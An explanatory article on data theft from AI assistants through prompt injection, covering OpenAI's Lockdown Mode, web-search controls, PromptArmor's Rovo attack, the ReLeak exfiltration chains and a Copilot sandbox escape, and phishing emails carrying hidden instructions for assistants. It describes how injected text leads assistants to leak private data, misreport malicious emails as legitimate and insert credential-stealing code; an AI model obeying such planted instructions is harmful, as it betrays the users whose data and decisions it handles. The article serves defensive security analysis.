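Every check on outgoing requests sometimes mistakenly lets private data through, but an assistant with no network access doesn't need one. In February 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that removes most of ChatGPT's ways of contacting outside servers. In December the team that discovered EchoLeak published ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. In one of them, Microsoft's own servers sent the data out minutes after the conversation ended.

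### What Lockdown Mode switches off

OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode on 13 February to organisations that use ChatGPT in business, education and healthcare. It described the setting as meant for a small group of people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users do not need it (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). In June OpenAI extended it to personal accounts, including free ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

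The setting switches features off rather than trying to recognise attacks, so it works the same way even if a hostile email has completely fooled the model. The table pairs each restriction listed in *Lockdown Mode*, OpenAI's help page for the setting, with the outgoing route it closes.

| Feature | What changes | Route that this closes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages | A page request with private data in its address |
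| Images | ChatGPT may leave images out of answers and cannot fetch them from the web | The image request that a browser makes when an answer appears |
| Deep Research | Off | Page requests from the research agent on OpenAI's servers |
| Agent mode | Off | Anything the agent could type, submit or open on a website |
| Canvas | The user cannot give ChatGPT's code network access | Requests from a program that ChatGPT has written |
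| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse | A file request with private data in its address |
| Apps, on personal accounts | No live access or write actions that conflict with the protections | Searches and entries sent to another company's service |

Users can still upload files, and ChatGPT can still generate pictures.

In Canvas, the part of ChatGPT for writing documents and small programs, ChatGPT normally asks the user before letting a program contact the network. Lockdown Mode differs from a request hold in that the user cannot approve the connection. This protects users who would click "Allow" after many similar questions, but it also stops users who have a good reason to allow the connection.

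### Why a stored copy reveals nothing

Suppose an injected instruction makes ChatGPT open `pictures.example/guide?code=493817`. With ordinary browsing, an OpenAI server contacts `pictures.example`, and the login code appears in the outsider's log. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can only look for the address among pages OpenAI has already saved. None is saved under that address, so ChatGPT gets nothing, and the failed look-up stays on OpenAI's machines.

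If the model requests plain `pictures.example/guide` instead, and OpenAI has saved that page, ChatGPT can read the saved copy. The site's log has an entry from the day OpenAI saved the page, perhaps weeks earlier, but no new one.

Cached browsing also stops leaks through ChatGPT's choice of pages, which OpenAI's public-address check could only slow down. When ChatGPT reads stored copies, the outsider learns nothing from which pages it opens, how many, or in what order.

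A cache protects data only if, unlike Gmail's image proxy, it never forwards a requested web address to the site. If a page isn't in the cache, the cache must report it as missing instead of fetching it. OpenAI states that no live requests leave its controlled network during cached browsing. Reading a page must also not trigger a refresh, or the site's owner could tell which pages people were choosing.

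Saved pages go out of date, and OpenAI warns that search results may be stale, limited or unavailable. This makes almost no difference to someone looking up how a 1998 law defines a term, but it rules out a useful answer on whether a flight is on time. A private parcel-tracking page should not be in the cache at all. The Next Web considers the trade-off worthwhile for anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT, even though the agent and research features lose most of their usefulness.

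Stored pages and uploaded files can still contain hostile instructions. These can no longer send data out through browsing, but they can make an answer wrong, for example by replacing a supplier's bank details in a summary. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* calls the setting a "band-aid" for this reason. That is fair for prompt injection in general, but data theft succeeds only if the data gets out, and Lockdown Mode blocks most ways of sending it.

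### Apps, Codex and the off switch

OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leak. It says that risk may remain through apps that are still enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and newly discovered techniques.

Apps connect ChatGPT to services such as email and file storage. In Lockdown Mode on personal accounts, ChatGPT can still read data it has already copied from an app, as The Decoder explains, but shopping agents and the personal finance feature do not work. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode still lets administrators choose which apps, and which actions within each app, employees may use, because some work depends on apps.

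OpenAI's advice to these administrators depends on what an action could reveal and to whom. Reading from a trusted app can expose private data to an attacker's instructions, but it is a poor way to send data out because it leaves nothing for an outsider to find. OpenAI advises against even read actions in untrusted apps, presumably because the app's operator can see from the request what ChatGPT is looking for. Write actions, such as adding a comment or a calendar entry, are riskier. OpenAI recommends allowing them only in trusted apps and when the administrator is confident that no malicious person can see the result.

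But output that only the user can read can still leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork leaked files through messages to its own user because Teams loaded the images in them. An administrator therefore also has to know what other programs will do with the assistant's output.

An administrator can connect an app more safely by maintaining an index for ChatGPT to search. This works much like cached browsing, because ChatGPT sends fewer requests to the app's provider. OpenAI still rates it as medium risk because the index may hold sensitive information that could leave by another route.

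Lockdown Mode does not restrict Codex's network access, although PromptArmor had shown in the spring that Codex could leak a user's legal correspondence. Codex has separate network settings, where users can list allowed sites and types of request. OpenAI now labels these settings "Elevated Risk" and explains what turning on access would change. The label may help users decide whether to turn it on, but it doesn't block any requests afterwards.

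On a personal account, the user can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This is convenient for checking a flight, and reasonably safe if the chat has no access to anything private. But Lockdown Mode does not change ChatGPT's memory, and Rehberger showed in 2024 that hostile instructions can persist there. If an instruction from a stored page or an uploaded file were saved to memory during a locked chat, it might take effect in a later chat with the setting off. OpenAI's other safeguards, including the public-address check, would then have to stop it.

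Lockdown Mode is off by default, so it will probably protect mainly people who already worry about data theft. Mozilla's image blocker was also optional, and few people knew about it in 2003.

### Switches for web search

Microsoft and Anthropic offer narrower controls. Microsoft's "Allow Web Search" policy lets administrators decide which employees can use web search in Copilot, and in which of its two modes, Work and Web. According to Microsoft, Copilot records every search query it sends, and investigators can link each query to the prompt and the answer. Employees can also turn off web content for themselves. In 2026 Microsoft extended that choice to more parts of Copilot, still subject to the administrators' policy.

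These controls apply to the queries that Copilot writes from a user's prompt and sends to Bing. Microsoft publishes examples of these queries. The controls help a company limit and review searches, but loading an image in an answer is not a search, so a company that turns off web search cannot assume that it has also blocked exfiltration through images.

Anthropic offers a stronger control, but only for code that Claude runs in Claude Science, a program for research work. A filter on the user's computer lets that code connect only to listed sites. According to Anthropic's *Network requirements*, each user manages the list by default, but an administrator can take it over or disable the code's network access entirely. Disabling access has little effect on researchers whose code needs only local files, but those whose code downloads software or public data would have to obtain it another way.

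Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, had a web search switch that blocked less network access than its name suggested. Rovo works with Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user uploads a guide to organising tasks, of the kind people find online, and asks Rovo to tidy up their Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo add data from tickets and Confluence documents to an outsider's web address and open it without asking for approval. Someone who reopens the chat later sees sensible suggestions for the tickets and no sign of the web request.

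The attack worked even after an administrator had disabled web search for the whole organisation. That setting stopped Rovo from searching but left it the tool for opening search results, which accepted any address, including one that Rovo had composed from private data. PromptArmor notes that the instructions could arrive in a support ticket, which a stranger can often submit, instead of in the uploaded guide.

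Anthropic's rule for Claude's web fetch tool would normally have blocked such an address, because it had not appeared anywhere before Rovo wrote it. An administrator could also have easily detected the switch's failure by turning web search off, asking Rovo to open a page on the company's own server and checking the log for the request. Cardwell's email tester has used this method on mail programs since 2010.

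### ReLeak: three routes out of Copilot

Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim Labs, discovered EchoLeak before the network security company Cato Networks bought its parent firm in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the lab's researcher Simonovich published *ReLeak* (2026), which describes three new chains of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. All three begin with an email that an employee never has to open. When the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email, follows the instructions in it, and collects confidential data that the employee is allowed to read.

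Microsoft had defences against injected instructions, and Copilot did not obey blunt commands. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that instructions that looked like legitimate requests could still fool Copilot, much as EchoLeak's email had fooled an earlier classifier. Cato used AI agents to find the weak points. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agents, supervised by the researchers, wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts. The agents could therefore learn from refusals, which is a good reason not to rely on the model alone for defence.

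The three chains differ in how the data left:

| Route | What contacted the outsider's server | When | Date of fix in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An image in Copilot's answer | Bing | When the browser loaded the image | 15 November |
| A link in a file that Copilot created | Microsoft's background processing | One to eight minutes after the chat ended, in tests | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot ran | The code itself | While it was running | 17 September |

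The image route, CVE-2026-124115, was the most familiar because, as in SearchLeak, Bing's server forwarded data that Copilot had written into an image address. This time the attack needed no click. Varonis had published SearchLeak on 15 June, six weeks before Cato sent Microsoft its first report. Microsoft evidently had not yet closed every way of using Bing to forward data. Fixing a single attack is quicker than removing the forwarding service behind it, but it leaves the service available to the next attacker who finds a way to reach it.

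In the second chain, CVE-2026-124132, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in its address. It saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. Microsoft's background processing then opened the link, even if the employee never looked at the file.

The third chain, CVE-2026-78501, used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short Python programs for jobs like calculations. The interpreter runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave it. Cato's researchers got past the restriction and sent data straight to an outside server. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft rated this flaw critical. Its severity score is 8.6 out of 10, raised from an initial 7.4.

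Another team had broken out of Copilot's sandbox that summer. On 6 August, the security company Rubrik published ChatMate, an attack that starts when a user asks Copilot about a malicious document. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) explains that the attacker could then send Copilot prompts, read its replies and decide what to ask next. Being able to follow up on the first results makes a live connection like this more dangerous than a single leaked address. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) reports that the attack also reached from the sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

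Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took four to seven weeks to fix the sandbox and 12 to 16 weeks to fix each of the other two. One likely reason is that a sandbox has no legitimate traffic to preserve. Bing and the file services normally have to process outside addresses, so Microsoft had to separate harmful requests from useful ones.

Microsoft made all three fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code interpreter, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affected those agents.

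### Requests that leave after the conversation

The generated file bypassed nearly every defence that works when an answer appears. No Content Security Policy applied, because a server made the request. A sanitiser that cleaned Copilot's answer would have left a sentence such as "I have saved your report" unchanged, because the dangerous address was inside the report. A dialogue at the time of the request could not have helped either, since the employee might already have gone home. The employer's network monitoring would probably have missed the request, which started inside Microsoft's network.

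Server-side fetches already existed in Slack's link previews, and an earlier attack on ChatGPT's research agent also sent its request from the provider's servers. The new element was that the address was stored in a file. An address in a chat answer is dangerous mainly while a program is displaying the answer, but one in a file can leak its data whenever a program opens the file. Even if a company checks all its current programs, a search or preview tool it installs later could follow links in old documents.

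The delay before the request did not protect the victim, because no one used it to inspect the link. A login code valid for ten minutes would still have worked when it reached the outsider after eight minutes. But even one minute is enough time for a program to check every address in a short report.

That check is best done when the assistant saves the file, because the program still has the conversation and can find 493817 in both the link and the bank's email. A background process that runs minutes later has only the file, where `code=493817` looks like any other number in an address. It could still refuse to contact outside sites, but any previews or other features that depend on those links would stop working. Alternatively, the assistant's program could label the file with the private sources it drew on, so that later programs treat its links more strictly. The label would have to survive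 copying and conversion, which is hard to ensure once people email the file to each other.

Removing every outside link from generated files would be simpler. A table of sales figures would lose almost nothing, but a research report is much harder to check without working links to its sources. A reasonable compromise would be to keep links that appeared in full in a source before Copilot began writing and remove those Copilot composed. As with the other address rules, the model could still encode a little data in its choice of links, but it could no longer put a paragraph of an email into one address.

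ReLeak also shows a gap in advice like OpenAI's about write actions. An assistant can leak data by saving a file to an employee's private folder, even though no outsider can open it. In Cato's tests, Microsoft's own software opened the link.

### Evidence of real attackers

Researchers built ReLeak, SearchLeak and the Rovo attack to demonstrate flaws, and Cato knew of no customers attacked through ReLeak. There is less evidence about attacks by criminals. On 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose emails contained hidden instructions for AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the findings.

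The email that Barracuda analysed looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters based on sender reputation. Its "From" and "To" lines contained the same address, a trick that could also get spam past Outlook's safe senders list in 2003. The email also gave the human reader the password to an encrypted attachment, whose contents security programs could not inspect. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malicious software.

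The hidden instructions were a fallback in case the reader ignored the message. They could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox, so that the reader would go back and open it. The attack was not zero-click, because the victim still had to act. Lockdown Mode would not have prevented the misleading summary, because producing it requires no outgoing request.

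Barracuda gives other examples from outside the laboratory. In one, an invoice email told the assistant to add a false task to its summary, which was to change the account to which the company pays a supplier. In another, hidden text in a CV asked an AI screening tool to give the candidate ten out of ten. In a third, closer to data theft, instructions planted in web documentation could make a coding assistant add a line of code to a program so that it sends out login details when someone later runs it.

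These findings are good evidence that criminals write emails for AI assistants as well as for people, but much weaker evidence of how common the practice is or how well it works. Barracuda did not say how far the campaign had spread, and it sells protection against such emails. The campaign did not include an automatic leak like the one Cato demonstrated, although Barracuda warns that injected instructions could ask an assistant to leak data.

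One of Barracuda's recommendations is to remove hidden elements and invisible characters from an email before an assistant reads it. Attackers often hid instructions in HTML comments, which mail programs do not display, in text styled to be invisible, or in zero-width characters. Removing these is worthwhile regardless, because readers cannot see them and so lose nothing. But it would not stop instructions worded as an ordinary request, like EchoLeak's.

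The lack of known victims is only modestly reassuring, because these attacks leave little for a victim to notice. Rovo's chat looked normal afterwards, and in ReLeak's second chain the employee's computer did not send the request. Microsoft is better placed to look for past leaks than its customers or Cato, because Microsoft's servers made the requests. The record of flaws is also incomplete. The Next Web mentions attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft for which all three companies paid the researchers but published no warning.

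Criminals may also have had little need for zero-click leaks so far. A password-protected attachment is easy to make and works whichever email program the victim uses, while ReLeak required detailed knowledge of one company's product and stopped working once Microsoft fixed the flaw. In June, according to The Decoder, OpenAI told users that prompt injection was "not currently a major risk" but could become one as attackers improved. OpenAI's current help page omits this reassurance and calls prompt injection a known security risk. Cato's use of AI agents to search for flaws suggests that such attacks are becoming easier to develop, for criminals as well as researchers.
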